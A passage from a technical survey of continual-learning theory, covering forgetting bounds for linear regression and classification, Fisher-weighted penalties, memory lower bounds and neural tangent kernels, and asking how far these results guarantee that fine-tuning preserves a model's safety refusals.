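In the example this is $\tfrac12(2-1)=+0.5$ in the first column and $\tfrac12(0-1)=-0.5$ in the second. The formula doesn't require a joint solution or an old target. It is the most useful part of the analysis for a safety constraint, but it works only for an input $x$ that somebody has thought to check.

### Near-total forgetting in small steps

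With two tasks and $\|w^*\|\le 1$, the loss on the first can't exceed 0.25, but with many tasks the model can forget almost everything. Evron and colleagues build a sequence in which each task is nearly the same as the one before. In a model with two weights, each task's solutions form a line through $w^*$, turned by a small angle from the previous task's line. Each projection shortens the error vector only slightly, so the vector stays long as it slowly rotates.

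Suppose that after the first task the error has length 1, and that 90 further tasks each turn the line by one degree. Each projection multiplies the squared length by $\cos^2 1^\circ$, so 97% of it remains after 90 tasks. The error now points along the first task's input, so the output there is off by 0.986. No single task moved that output by more than about 0.018, so a developer who compared each version of the model only with the one before would see a negligible change. If the safety margin was 0.5 and the drift was downward, the 31st task would break the constraint.

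To make the average over all tasks large as well, Evron and colleagues place most of the tasks close to the first one. The forgetting then comes within a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its maximum of 1, though the construction needs about 7,200 tasks to exceed 0.9. A single $w^*$ solves all of these tasks, so joint realisability does not prevent this kind of drift.

### Repeating and shuffling the tasks

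The sequence above causes so much forgetting because training never returns to the first task. If two tasks alternate, the factor for each angle becomes $(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}(1-\cos^2\theta)$ after $k$ rounds of training, and the worst possible forgetting falls to roughly $1/(2e(k-1))$, or about 0.01 after 20 rounds. The angle that causes the most forgetting also shrinks, from 45 degrees after two rounds to 13 degrees after 20, so whether similar tasks lead to more forgetting depends on how often training repeats them.

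For a fixed cycle of $T\ge3$ tasks, Evron and colleagues prove that the worst-case forgetting after $k \ge T^2$ rounds is at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$. They also prove a second bound, $T^2(d-r_{\max})/(2k)$, which is tighter after enough rounds. Here $d$ is the number of weights and $r_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent inputs in any task. For a lower bound, they construct cycles on which forgetting is still at least $T^2/(24ek)$. Forgetting therefore approaches zero, but the first upper bound shrinks slowly. With ten tasks, it drops below 1, the maximum possible forgetting, only after 10,000 rounds.

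Random task order gives a better guarantee. If each round picks one of the $T$ tasks at random, the 2022 paper bounds the expected forgetting by $9(d-r)/k$, where $r$ is the average number of independent inputs per task. This bound no longer depends on $T$, but for a model with a billion weights, $d-r$ is too large for the bound to be useful.

*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on the number of weights. It showed that learning a task to convergence is the same as taking one gradient step on half the squared distance from $w$ to the task's nearest solution. The gradient of this loss is the vector from that solution to $w$, so a step of size 1 lands exactly on the solution. Learning tasks in random order is therefore stochastic gradient descent, and a bound on how fast its final weights converge also bounds forgetting. However,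 a step of size 1 is unusually large, and most existing theorems either required smaller steps or applied only to the average of the weights over all steps.

Later papers improved the rate. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper analysis of plain training. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) changes the training by adding a penalty for moving away from the previous weights and making it stronger from task to task, or equivalently by taking fewer gradient steps on each successive task. It also proves that no method can beat a rate of $1/k$ in the worst case.

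Plain training turned out to be just as good. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) came closer to the limit. Two months later, Dereziński and Dong reached it with a proof that ChatGPT Pro found using an approach Gemini Deep Think had suggested. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gives a simpler proof with an explicit constant.

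| Bound | Training | Rate | Value at $k=10{,}000$, constants omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | plain | $1/k^{1/4}$ | 0.1 |
| Attia and colleagues, 2025 | plain | $1/k^{1/2}$ | 0.01 |
| Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 | increasing penalty | $1/k$ | 0.0001 |
| Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 | plain | $1/k^{3/4}$ | 0.001 |
| Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 | plain | $1/k$ | 0.0001 |

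Stopping early, as Levinstein and colleagues do, reduces forgetting in the two-weight model but leaves task B only partly learned. Halfway through task B, the weights are $(0.75,-0.25)$. The output on the old input is 0.75, compared with 0.5 at convergence, and the output on the new input is 0.5 instead of the wanted 0. A constraint that the old output stay above 0.6 would hold at this point and fail at convergence. Real fine-tuning also usually stops before convergence, so the projection is better read as a point that training moves toward but usually doesn't reach.

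### What the average leaves out

All of these rates for random orders are for the loss averaged over tasks, which can be small even when one task is forgotten. If the two-weight model learns task A, the safety task, and then 99 copies of task B, the first copy lowers the output on task A from 1 to 0.5 and the other 98 change nothing. The loss on task A is then 0.25, but the average over the 100 tasks is 0.0025. Shuffling the 100 tasks helps only if task A comes last, which has a 1% chance of happening.

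The best available bound has the same gap. Schliserman and Koren show that for a model that starts from zero weights, with half the squared error as the loss, the expected forgetting is at most

$$\frac{10\,R^2\,\|w^*\|^2}{k},$$

where $R$ is the most by which any data matrix stretches a vector. Multiplying by $k$ gives a limit of $10R^2\|w^*\|^2$ on the total loss, and for a task that appeared only once this is also all the bound guarantees. Yet the loss on a single task can never exceed $\tfrac12R^2\|w^*\|^2$, because projections never lengthen the error. So for a task trained once, the optimal theorem is twenty times weaker than a limit that needs no theorem.

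The guarantee for an individual task improves if the task recurs. Schliserman and Koren's bound on the average loss over all $T$ tasks is about $4.5R^2\|w^*\|^2/k$, so the expected loss on any one task is at most $T$ times that bound. This is better than the trivial limit once $k$ exceeds $9T$, when each task has come up about nine times. For tasks repeated in a fixed cycle, the main proof in the 2022 paper includes a separate bound for each task. With ten tasks, the bound for the first becomes informative after about 40 cycles.

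Safety training is rarely repeated in this way. Mixing stored safety examples into a customer's fine-tuning data, as the DER method does, would repeat the old task, but this changes the training procedure, and the theorems don't cover customers who skip this step.

One of the 2025 results doesn't require tasks to repeat. If $T$ tasks each appear once in random order, Evron and colleagues bound the expected forgetting by a constant times $1/T^{1/4}$. The order has to be random, because the slowly turning sequence also shows each task once and doesn't satisfy this bound. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, study a rule that always trains next on the unused task whose solutions lie farthest from the current weights. The rule beats random order in their experiments on random data, but it can also fail. For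 any $d\ge30$, they construct $d-1$ tasks in $d$ dimensions on which it leaves an average loss of at least $\tfrac18-\tfrac1{4d}$, on a scale where the maximum is 1, so this lower bound doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows.

Safety training always comes before any training the customer does, so a theorem about average forgetting over random task orders gives little assurance to a developer who cares most about preserving safety.

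### Exact targets and the size of inputs

The theory requires a target for each old input, and a constraint doesn't provide one. An easy fix is to use the safety-trained model's output as the target. If that output is 1.3 on an input where the requirement is at least 1, the target is 1.3, and forgetting measures how far the output has moved since. The output can fall by up to 0.3 before it violates the constraint.

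This repair makes joint realisability a stronger assumption. It now requires weights that fit the new data and also reproduce every old output exactly, even though the constraint allows any value of 1 or more. The theory of linear classification avoids this by treating the constraint as an inequality.

Input size matters more for a safety constraint than for a task. Evron and colleagues assume that no data matrix increases a vector's length, and they call this "merely a technical assumption on the data scale". They are right for a regression task, because dividing all inputs and targets by the same number rescales the loss without changing the solutions. But a safety constraint also covers inputs outside the training data, and rescaling the training set does not limit their size. If an input is $R$ times as large, the change in its output is $R$ times as large and the squared change is $R^2$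 times as large. Schliserman and Koren's bound contains $R^2$ for the same reason. To apply that bound to a constraint, $R$ would have to be at least the size of the largest input the constraint covers.

For example, the weights $(1,0)$ give an output of 1 on every input of the form $(1,s)$ with $s\ge0$. After training on task B, the output is $0.5-0.5s$, which is 0.5 at $s=0$ and $-4$ at $s=9$. The forgetting on the training input $(1,0)$ is 0.25 and the squared change at $(1,9)$ is 25.

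### When the old inputs span the whole space

Joint realisability becomes a much stronger assumption as the number of old inputs grows. If the two-weight model has a second old input, $(0,1)$, on which the trained weights $(1,0)$ give 0, the two old inputs span the plane. The old task then has only one solution, $(1,0)$, so any joint solution must also be $(1,0)$. Assuming a joint solution exists therefore means that the model solves the new task before training on it, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Forgetting is zero because the assumption excludes every new task that would change the weights.

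Evron and colleagues exclude this case by requiring fewer independent inputs than weights. Their bound of $9(d-r)/k$ shrinks to zero as $r$ approaches the excluded value $d$. A requirement to refuse every harmful request is probably close to the excluded case, at least in a linear model with a moderate number of features, because such varied inputs are likely to span the space. Task B, with its target of 0 on $(1,1)$, now contradicts the old task and falls outside the theory, but gradient descent on it still ends at $(0.5,-0.5)$.

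The contradiction came from the exact targets. If the same two inputs have constraints instead, some weights can satisfy both. Suppose the output on $(1,0)$ must be at least 0.4 and the output on $(0,1)$ must stay between $-0.6$ and $0.6$. The acceptable weights then form a strip of the plane that includes $(0.5,-0.5)$.

The 2025 paper by Evron and colleagues defends joint realisability by arguing that models with many surplus weights can usually fit all their training data at once. It adds that the assumption rules out cases where forgetting is beneficial because a new task contradicts an old one. Both arguments are reasonable for a list of tasks, and benign fine-tuning data and a finite set of refusal examples can very likely be fitted together. But a safety constraint may require one setting of the weights to fit the fine-tuning data and also keep the exact outputs on every harmful request.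 Surplus weights make this plausible only while the harmful requests don't use up the surplus. Theories that drop the assumption usually allow random errors in the targets instead. Levinstein and colleagues point out that these theories almost always need strong assumptions about the inputs, such as that every task draws them independently from the same kind of distribution.

### Why infinitely many inputs cost nothing here

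Spanning inputs also make forgetting easier to monitor. In a linear model, if $d$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_d$ span the space, any input $x$ is a combination $c_1x_1+\dots+c_dx_d$, and the change in the output on $x$ is the same combination of the changes on $x_1,\dots,x_d$. The changes on these $d$ inputs therefore determine the change on every other input, so a constraint on infinitely many inputs is no harder to monitor than one on $d$ inputs, as long as the coefficients $c_i$ stay moderate.

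Errors on other inputs in the span can be large when the training inputs are nearly parallel. For example, if a model starts from zero weights and trains alternately on the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(\cos1^\circ,\sin1^\circ)$, 50 times each, with targets generated by $w^*=(0,1)$, its forgetting is about 0.00015. But on the input $(0,1)$, the model outputs 0.015, while the joint solution gives 1. Writing $(0,1)$ as a combination of the two training inputs takes coefficients of about 57, which turn small errors on those inputs into a large error on $(0,1)$.

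The weights in this example are still almost as far from $w^*$ as they were after the first task, although the loss on both tasks is nearly zero. Evron and colleagues stress this difference. Their bounds on forgetting hold for all data, but no such bound exists for the distance to $w^*$. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) constructs systems of equations on which the cyclic method converges arbitrarily slowly. This slow convergence is harmless for a learned task, because only the loss on the task's own inputs matters. A safety constraint also covers inputs that no task contained, so the distance to $w^*$ matters for it.

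Even with well-spread inputs, the argument depends on outputs being linear in the weights. Consider a model with one weight and output $\sin(wx)$. The weights $w=0$ and $w=2\pi$ both give 0 at every whole number $x$, so the two models agree on infinitely many inputs. At $x=0.25$, however, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. A language model is also nonlinear in its weights, and unchanged refusals on a list of test prompts, however long, do not by themselves determine how it responds to other prompts.

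## Linear classification: safety as a set of acceptable weights

A classifier only has to be right by a sufficient margin, whereas regression requires exact targets. Evron and colleagues (2023) build a theory of forgetting in linear classification on this fact, and their theory is the closest in form to a safety constraint among the main analyses.

The output is again $w\cdot x$. Each example has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, which can stand for "refuse" and "answer". The margin is $y\,w\cdot x$, and the model classifies the example correctly when the margin is positive. The acceptable set of task $m$, whose examples form the set $S_m$, is

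$$\mathcal{W}_m = \{w : y\,w\cdot x \ge 1 \text{ for every } (x,y)\in S_m\}.$$

The threshold of 1 only fixes a scale, because doubling the weights doubles every margin. Joint separability replaces joint realisability and means that some weight vector lies in every task's set. $\mathcal{W}^*$ denotes the intersection of these sets, and $w^*$ denotes the shortest vector in it.

### Training as projection onto a set

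Because the usual classification losses have no minimum on separable data, Evron and colleagues add a weak penalty for leaving the previous weights, which creates one. On task $t$, training minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in S_t} e^{-y\,w\cdot x} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2,$$

and the theory describes what happens as $\lambda$ approaches 0. An example with margin $m$ contributes a loss of $e^{-m}$, which falls to $\lambda$ at $m=\ln(1/\lambda)$. Beyond roughly that point, a larger margin saves less loss than it costs in penalty. Every example therefore ends with a margin of about $\ln(1/\lambda)$ or more, and the penalty keeps the weights as near to their starting point as this allows. After division by $\ln(1/\lambda)$, the result is the point of $\mathcal{W}_t$ nearest to $w_{t-1}$, its projection onto the acceptable set. For a task with one example, the projection is

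$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{\max(0,\;1-y\,x\cdot w_{t-1})}{\|x\|^2}\,y\,x.$$

This is the Kaczmarz rule from regression, except that the correction is zero if the example already has a margin of at least 1. Training moves the weights only as far as the edge of the acceptable set, so the theory does not rely on an old-task optimum.

The limit is a strong idealisation. In a model with one weight and one example, $x=1$, a penalty strength of 0.001 gives a weight of 5.25, which is only 76% of $\ln(1/\lambda)$. The weight reaches 97% of $\ln(1/\lambda)$ at a strength of $e^{-200}$, which Evron and colleagues used in a simulation. Stopping early instead of penalising gives the same result when each task has one example, but not in general. In their simulation with a two-example task, the weights pointed at 166.8 degrees after early stopping and at 163.1 degrees with the weak penalty.

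### Worst-example forgetting

Evron and colleagues define the forgetting of task $m$ as the largest squared shortfall on any of its examples:

$$F_m(w) = \max_{(x,y)\in S_m}\;\max(0,\;1-y\,w\cdot x)^2.$$

A good result on one example can't offset a bad one on another, and a margin above 1 counts as no forgetting. In the regression section, an output that should have been at least 1 ended at 1.5 in one case and 0.5 in another, and the squared forgetting was 0.25 in both. Under the new definition, the forgetting is 0 for the harmless output of 1.5 and 0.25 for the harmful output of 0.5. As long as $F_m$ is below 1, the model still classifies every old example correctly.

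A short argument bounds this quantity. Let $v$ be the point of $\mathcal{W}_m$ nearest to $w$. Since $v$ has a margin of at least 1 on every example, the shortfall of $w$ on any example is at most $y\,(v-w)\cdot x$, which is at most $\|v-w\|\,\|x\|$. Writing $d$ for distance and $R$ for the largest input norm,

$$F_m(w) \le d(w,\mathcal{W}_m)^2\,R^2.$$

Projecting onto a convex set never moves a point farther from any member of that set. The jointly acceptable set $\mathcal{W}^*$ lies inside every task's set, so no projection increases the distance from the weights to $\mathcal{W}^*$.

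Suppose that safety training teaches a two-weight model to refuse $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The acceptable set is then $w_1\ge1$, $w_2\ge1$, and training from zero ends at $(1,1)$. The new task has one positive example, $(-1,0.5)$. This imposes the same condition as a negative example at $(1,-0.5)$, so it could be a customer's harmless request that partly resembles the harmful $(1,0)$ and that the model should answer. The output on $(-1,0.5)$ is $-0.5$, which is 1.5 too low. The squared length of the input is 1.25, so training adds $1.2\times(-1,0.5)$ and arrives at

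$$w=(-0.2,\,1.6).$$

The output on $(1,0)$ is now $-0.2$, so the model answers a request it used to refuse. The forgetting is $1.2^2=1.44$. The bound is also $1.44$, because the weights are 1.2 from the old acceptable set and the old inputs have length 1.

The weights $(1,4)$ would have satisfied all three conditions. The model's distance from them was 4.12 at the start, 3 after safety training and 2.68 after the new task. Fine-tuning on the new task therefore moved the model closer to weights that satisfy all three conditions, but broke the safety constraint in the same step.

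Neither guarantee requires a list of the old inputs. Let $\mathcal{A}$ contain all weights with a margin of at least 1 on every harmful request, including requests nobody has written down. Let $D$ be the distance, just after safety training, from the weights to the nearest ones that lie in $\mathcal{A}$ and also satisfy all later tasks. This distance never exceeds $D$, however many of those tasks follow, so no harmful request of norm up to $R$ falls short of the margin of 1 by more than $DR$. In the example, this limit is 3 and the actual shortfall is 1.2. However, calculating $D$ requires knowing $\mathcal{A}$, and the limit rules out a wrong answer only if $DR$ is below 1.

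### Slow drift and repeated tasks

The distance never grows, but it may not shrink either. Evron and colleagues construct a sequence of tasks in three dimensions, each with a single example of length 1. The examples are evenly spaced around a circle slightly above a horizontal plane through the origin, so a long vertical weight vector satisfies them all. With more tasks, consecutive examples get closer together and each projection moves the weights less. In their plots, the worst forgetting during training still comes close to $\|w^*\|^2R^2$, the largest value the theory allows.

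The third dimension matters because the regression section's two-weight example does no damage if each target becomes a lower limit. In that example, 90 turns of one degree each were enough to ruin the model. With lower limits, depending on the starting point, either every new limit already holds and the weights don't change, or every correction raises the output on the first input. Upper limits on the later inputs can still lower that output.

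When tasks recur, forgetting shrinks exponentially. Write $C$ for $\|w^*\|^2R^2$, which Evron and colleagues call the problem complexity. If each round picks one of $T$ tasks at random, the expected worst forgetting over all tasks after $k$ rounds is at most

$$C\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{4TC}\right),$$

and a similar bound with $16T^2$ in place of $4T$, and an extra factor of 4, holds for a fixed cycle of three or more tasks. The reason is that the jointly acceptable set has an interior. At $2w^*$ every margin is at least 2, and a step of length $1/R$ changes no margin by more than 1, so the set contains a whole ball of radius $1/R$. In regression, the joint solutions form a flat set with no interior, and for that setting there is no exponential bound that depends only on $C$ and the number of tasks.

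In the example, alternating between the two tasks reduces the forgetting by 36% per cycle, from 1.44 to 0.92 and then 0.59. From the second cycle on, the model again refuses $(1,0)$, though only barely at first. After ten cycles the forgetting is 0.026. The theorem's bound for two alternating tasks, $C\exp(-k/4C)$ with $C = 21.25$, is much looser and is still 16.8 after ten cycles.

$C$ could be very large for safety training because, as shown earlier, two inputs with opposite labels require weights of length at least $2/\|x-x'\|$. If a harmful and a harmless request both have length $R$ and lie $R/100$ apart, $C$ is at least 40,000. With ten tasks in random order, the bound then falls below 1 only after about 17 million rounds.

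In 2025, Evron and colleagues proved a rate that does not depend on the complexity. Their analysis of regression tasks as gradient steps carries over to projections onto any convex set. For tasks in random order, the expected forgetting, averaged over tasks, is at most

$$\frac{7\,\|w^*\|^2R^2}{k^{1/4}}.$$

Complexity no longer affects how fast the bound shrinks, but it still multiplies the bound. With the $C$ of 21.25 from the example, this bound falls below 1 after about 490 million rounds, while the exponential bound for two tasks in random order needs about 520 rounds. The 2025 theorem is more useful because, like its counterpart for regression, it holds even if no task repeats. It also shares that counterpart's weaknesses. It requires a random task order, although the paper notes that real tasks often change gradually, and it bounds only an average over tasks.

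Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, drop the penalty and run plain gradient descent for a fixed number of steps on each task. If jointly separable tasks recur in a cycle or at random, the weights converge to the direction of $w^*$, which has the largest joint margin. This result is stronger than the 2023 paper's, because projections can converge to a point of $\mathcal{W}^*$ that is up to twice as long as $w^*$ and in another direction.

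### Weighting the penalty by Fisher information

EWC weights its penalty by the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Evron and colleagues examine in their 2023 paper what the full matrix would achieve, and the result differs between regression and classification.

In regression with squared error, the Fisher matrix is proportional to $B=\sum x x^\top$, summed over the old inputs. The penalty for moving from the old weights $w_{\text{old}}$ to $w$ is then proportional to

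$$(w-w_{\text{old}})^\top B\,(w-w_{\text{old}}) = \sum\,(x\cdot w-x\cdot w_{\text{old}})^2 = \sum\,(x\cdot w-y)^2.$$

The last step holds because the old weights fit every old target exactly, which makes the penalty equal to the old loss. A joint solution brings both the new loss and the penalty to zero, so training finds one without any forgetting, whatever the strength of the penalty.

In classification, the old outputs don't have to equal a target, so the last step fails. The penalty measures changes in the old outputs and is the same for a rise as for an equal fall. In the example, both old outputs are 1, so the two old inputs get equal weight and the Fisher matrix is proportional to the identity. Training with Fisher weighting therefore still ends at $(-0.2,1.6)$, where the penalty is $1.2^2+0.6^2=1.8$. At the acceptable point $(1,4)$, the penalty is $0^2+3^2=9$, entirely because the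 output on $(0,1)$ rises from 1 to 4, which the constraint allows.

The regression theorem assumes that the tasks are jointly realisable, so it would not cover this case if the three conditions were equalities. Targets of 1 on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ force the weights to be $(1,1)$, which give $-0.5$ on $(-1,0.5)$ instead of the required 1, so no weights meet all three targets. Training on them anyway, with a vanishing Fisher penalty, would again lead to $(-0.2,1.6)$. The penalty behaves the same way in classification and regression, but the two settings differ in which pairs of tasks count as compatible.

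Unlike the acceptable set, the Fisher matrix also depends on how often each old example appeared in training. Repeating one of the two old examples 100 times does not change the set, but it greatly changes the outcome of fine-tuning.

| Old examples | Weights after the new task | Worst forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, once each | $(-0.20,\,1.60)$ | 1.44 |
| $(1,0)$ 100 times, $(0,1)$ once | $(0.94,\,3.88)$ | 0.003 |
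| $(1,0)$ once, $(0,1)$ 100 times | $(-0.50,\,1.01)$ | 2.24 |

When $(0,1)$ is the common example, Fisher weighting does worse than an unweighted penalty. This could happen to a developer whose refusal data contain many versions of one harmful request and few of another.

Evron and colleagues also ran a case in which Fisher weighting worked. The old inputs gave a matrix with much larger entries for horizontal movement than for vertical, and the new task needed vertical movement. They add that in high dimensions the Fisher matrix is often zero in some directions, so the weights can move in those directions without penalty and without affecting any old example, but this protects only the listed examples.

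### Large inputs, conflicting data and a single pass

The theory deals with the missing optimum, but three of its other premises remain a problem for a safety constraint.

Every bound contains $R$, and without a limit on the inputs the acceptable set may have no interior. Suppose the constraint requires an output of at least 1 on every input $(1,s)$, where $s$ can be any number. The weights $(2,0)$ satisfy it with an output of 2 everywhere, but any nonzero $w_2$ violates it for some $s$. The acceptable set is the ray $w_1\ge1$ with $w_2=0$, and the argument for exponential convergence no longer works. If $s$ can only range from $-10$ to $10$, the condition becomes $w_1-10\,|w_2|\ge1$, and the set has an interior again.

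Dividing each input by its length makes $R = 1$ but leaves the complexity infinite, even if only the sign of the output matters. The outputs then come arbitrarily close to zero as $s$ grows, so no finite $w^*$ has a margin of 1 on all the inputs.

Benign fine-tuning data probably satisfy joint separability if the features distinguish harmful from harmless requests well, but data that label the harmful request $(1,0)$ "answer" do not. With such data, projection ends at $w_1=-1$, which fits the new data and violates the safety constraint. If the two tasks alternate, Jung and colleagues show that plain gradient descent converges to the minimum of the summed loss, which here is $w_1=0$. A logistic model with this weight refuses the harmful request half the time. This is a reasonable compromise between two tasks, but it still violates the constraint.

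The convergence rates also depend on tasks recurring or arriving in random order, and safety training usually meets neither condition. For a single pass, only the upper bound of $DR$ on the shortfall still applies.

### How much of the old task a learner has to keep

Evron and colleagues leave open whether some other weighting of the penalty would prevent forgetting in classification. Other researchers have asked more generally how much any learner must store about old tasks to avoid forgetting them.

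*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) starts from an arbitrary yes-or-no criterion for whether given weights handle a task. The weights that meet the criterion form the task's acceptable set, and this definition does not require a linear model, a loss or an optimum. A learner avoids forgetting if its weights stay in the intersection of the acceptable sets for all tasks so far.

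In their result about memory, two settings of the weights are equivalent if no possible task accepts one and rejects the other. Under certain conditions, a learner that never forgets must be able to reconstruct at least one member of every equivalence class that the old tasks still allow, because a future task might accept only one class, and the learner would have to know whether the old tasks accept it too. In the two-weight example, a future task might accept only weights very close to $(1.1,4)$, or only weights very close to $(0.9,4)$. A learner that no longer knows that the boundary lies at $w_1=1$ can't tell that the old task allows one and forbids the other.

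Knoblauch and colleagues think this explains why methods that store old examples tend to beat methods that penalise changes to the weights. In the introduction's comparison, DER did much better than EWC, which fits that pattern, but LwF also did well without storing any safety examples. The theorem's main condition is that future tasks can single out any equivalence class. Benign fine-tuning is far less varied, so it may require much less memory.

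The claim about NP-hardness is weaker. NP-hard problems are ones for which no efficient general algorithm is known. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that a learner that always finds a point in the intersection can also decide whether two acceptable sets overlap, which is NP-hard when the sets can be any polytopes (bounded shapes with flat sides). Their example is a linear model whose error must stay below a limit on every training example, so each set is an intersection of half-spaces. But finding a point common to a list of half-spaces is linear programming, which can be solved in polynomial time, so a learner that kept the list could find such a point efficiently. This objection doesn't apply to certain non-convex sets that the theorem also covers, and the acceptable sets of neural networks are generally not convex. Even for non-convex sets, though, NP-hardness concerns the worst sequence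 of tasks, and a customer's harmless data may be a much easier case.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, count the memory in bits. Their learner sees $k+1$ tasks one after another and can draw as many examples as it wants from the current one, but it carries only a limited number of bits to the next. At the end, its error rate must be at most $\varepsilon$ on every task. They assume that some rule in a known class labels all the tasks correctly, and prove that for some classes the learner needs at least a constant times

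$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. Here $b$ is the number of bits that describe one input, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. This is about as much memory as storing a sufficient training sample for each task, so in the worst case there is no saving from learning the tasks together.

The proof treats learning as a game with three players. Alice holds the early tasks and sends one message to Bob, who holds the last task. Bob sends one message to Charlie, who must label a test input. Bob's task contains negative examples close to one of Alice's many positive examples. Alice doesn't know which positive example that is, so a short message from her carries too little information about it. Bob can make up for this only with a very long message. A developer who trains a model for safety is in Alice's position,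 since the customer's data come later and could interfere with any part of the safety training.

For prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, $b$ is about 1,660 bits. With $k=10$, $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the formula gives 1.7 billion bits, or roughly 200 megabytes, ignoring the unknown constant. A large language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so this limit doesn't make forgetting inevitable. But the memory requirement grows with the length of the inputs and with $1/\varepsilon$, and a constraint that tolerates no failures needs $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than the probability of any single harmful request. Chen and colleagues also show that repeated passes over all the tasks reduce the memory needed almost to that of a single task, but for a safety constraint this again means returning to the old data.

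Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, describe a learner that never forgets by construction. It keeps the whole set of solutions and narrows it with each task:

$$\mathcal{K}_t = \text{the minimisers of } L_t \text{ within } \mathcal{K}_{t-1},$$

starting from all possible weights. If the tasks share a minimiser, $\mathcal{K}_t$ contains exactly the weights that solve every task so far. The learner has to store this set or something equivalent. That could be all the old data with their losses or, for convex losses, the equations that set the old gradients to zero. In linear regression, one solution is enough if the learner also stores the directions in which the weights can move without changing any old output.

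In the running example, the two old inputs span the plane, so the regression version would store the solution $(1,1)$ and no free directions, and the model could never learn anything new. Several practical methods work roughly this way, including orthogonal gradient descent, which removes from each gradient the part that would change old outputs. Storing the inequalities $w_1\ge1$ and $w_2\ge1$ instead leaves a quarter of the plane available, including $(1,4)$.

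The scheme needs a small change for classification, because the exponential and logistic losses have no minimisers on separable data, so $\mathcal{K}_1$ would be empty. A loss that reaches zero once the margin is 1, such as the squared shortfall, works because its minimisers are exactly the acceptable set. Peng and colleagues note that if the application sets the limit on each old loss, instead of the lowest loss achieved, their learner becomes constrained learning, which others already use for safety requirements.

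They also warn about conflicting tasks. If the solutions of two regression tasks form parallel lines, the learner stays on the old line and never solves the new task, and they call it "obsessed with the past". This is a failure when the tasks are equally important, but it is close to what a developer wants for safety, since a customer's data should not be able to override the constraint.

The ideal learner can't store a constraint on inputs that nobody has listed. Peng and colleagues' nearest result concerns rehearsal, which means training on a stored sample of old examples together with the new data. If a single setting of the weights minimises the expected loss on every task, the weights are bounded, and the loss changes at a limited rate, then the excess loss on new examples from the old distributions shrinks as the samples grow. The bound is small only when the number of stored examples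 per task is much larger than $n\log n$, where $n$ is the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, $n\log n$ is more than 150 billion. Even with that many examples, the guarantee covers only the average loss on requests from the same source as the sample.

A developer could also store a rule for judging outputs, such as the harm-scoring model that Dai and colleagues trained for Safe RLHF. The rule applies to any reply, including replies to requests outside the training data, so in that respect it describes the acceptable set better than any list of examples. But the developer can apply it only to replies that someone has thought to generate, and would still need a way to find the requests on which the fine-tuned model fails.

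## Neural tangent kernels: how training changes the output at any input

For a linear model, the update rule gives the signed change in the output on any input. Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, but almost the same formula holds for them as long as training moves the weights only slightly. Real fine-tuning meets this condition only some of the time. The formula doesn't require an old-task optimum or an old dataset, so it suits a safety constraint better than most of the theory of forgetting.

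### The kernel and the lazy regime

Let $f(x,w)$ be a single number that the network computes for an input $x$, such as the log-odds of a refusal, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradient $\phi(x)=\nabla_w f(x,w)$ lists how fast that number rises as each weight grows. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two such gradients:

$$K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x').$$

Suppose the network takes one gradient step on an input $x'$ with target $y'$, using half the squared error as the loss. The step adds $\eta\,(y'-f(x'))\,\phi(x')$ to the weights, so the output at any other input $x$ changes by about $\eta\,K(x,x')\,(y'-f(x'))$. The two outputs move in the same direction if the kernel is positive, and the output at $x$ does not change if the kernel is zero. In a linear model, $\phi(x)=x$ and the kernel is the inner product of the inputs.

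The gradients depend on the weights, so in general the kernel changes as the network learns. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the gradients stay almost constant, and

$$f(x,w)\approx f(x,w_0)+\phi(x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The network then behaves like a linear model with the fixed features $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. Arthur Jacot and colleagues, who introduced the kernel in 2018, proved that it stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide. The opposite of lazy training is feature learning, in which the network's internal representations change substantially.

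### The change in output after training on new data

Let $B$ be the new dataset and $r=y_B-f(B)$ the residual, meaning the targets minus the model's outputs before training. Stack the gradients $\phi(b)$ of the new examples as the rows of a matrix $\Phi_B$. Training with squared error and a penalty for leaving the old weights looks for the weight change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|r-\Phi_B\Delta\|^2+\lambda\|\Delta\|^2.$$

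At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\lambda\Delta=\Phi_B^\top(r-\Phi_B\Delta)$. The weight change is therefore a combination $\Phi_B^\top a$ of the new examples' gradients, with one coefficient per example. Substituting this back gives $(K(B,B)+\lambda I)\,a=r$, where $K(B,B)$ contains the kernel between every pair of new examples. The output at $x$ changes by $\phi(x)\cdot\Delta$, which is

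$$\delta(x)=K(x,B)\,\big(K(B,B)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}r.$$

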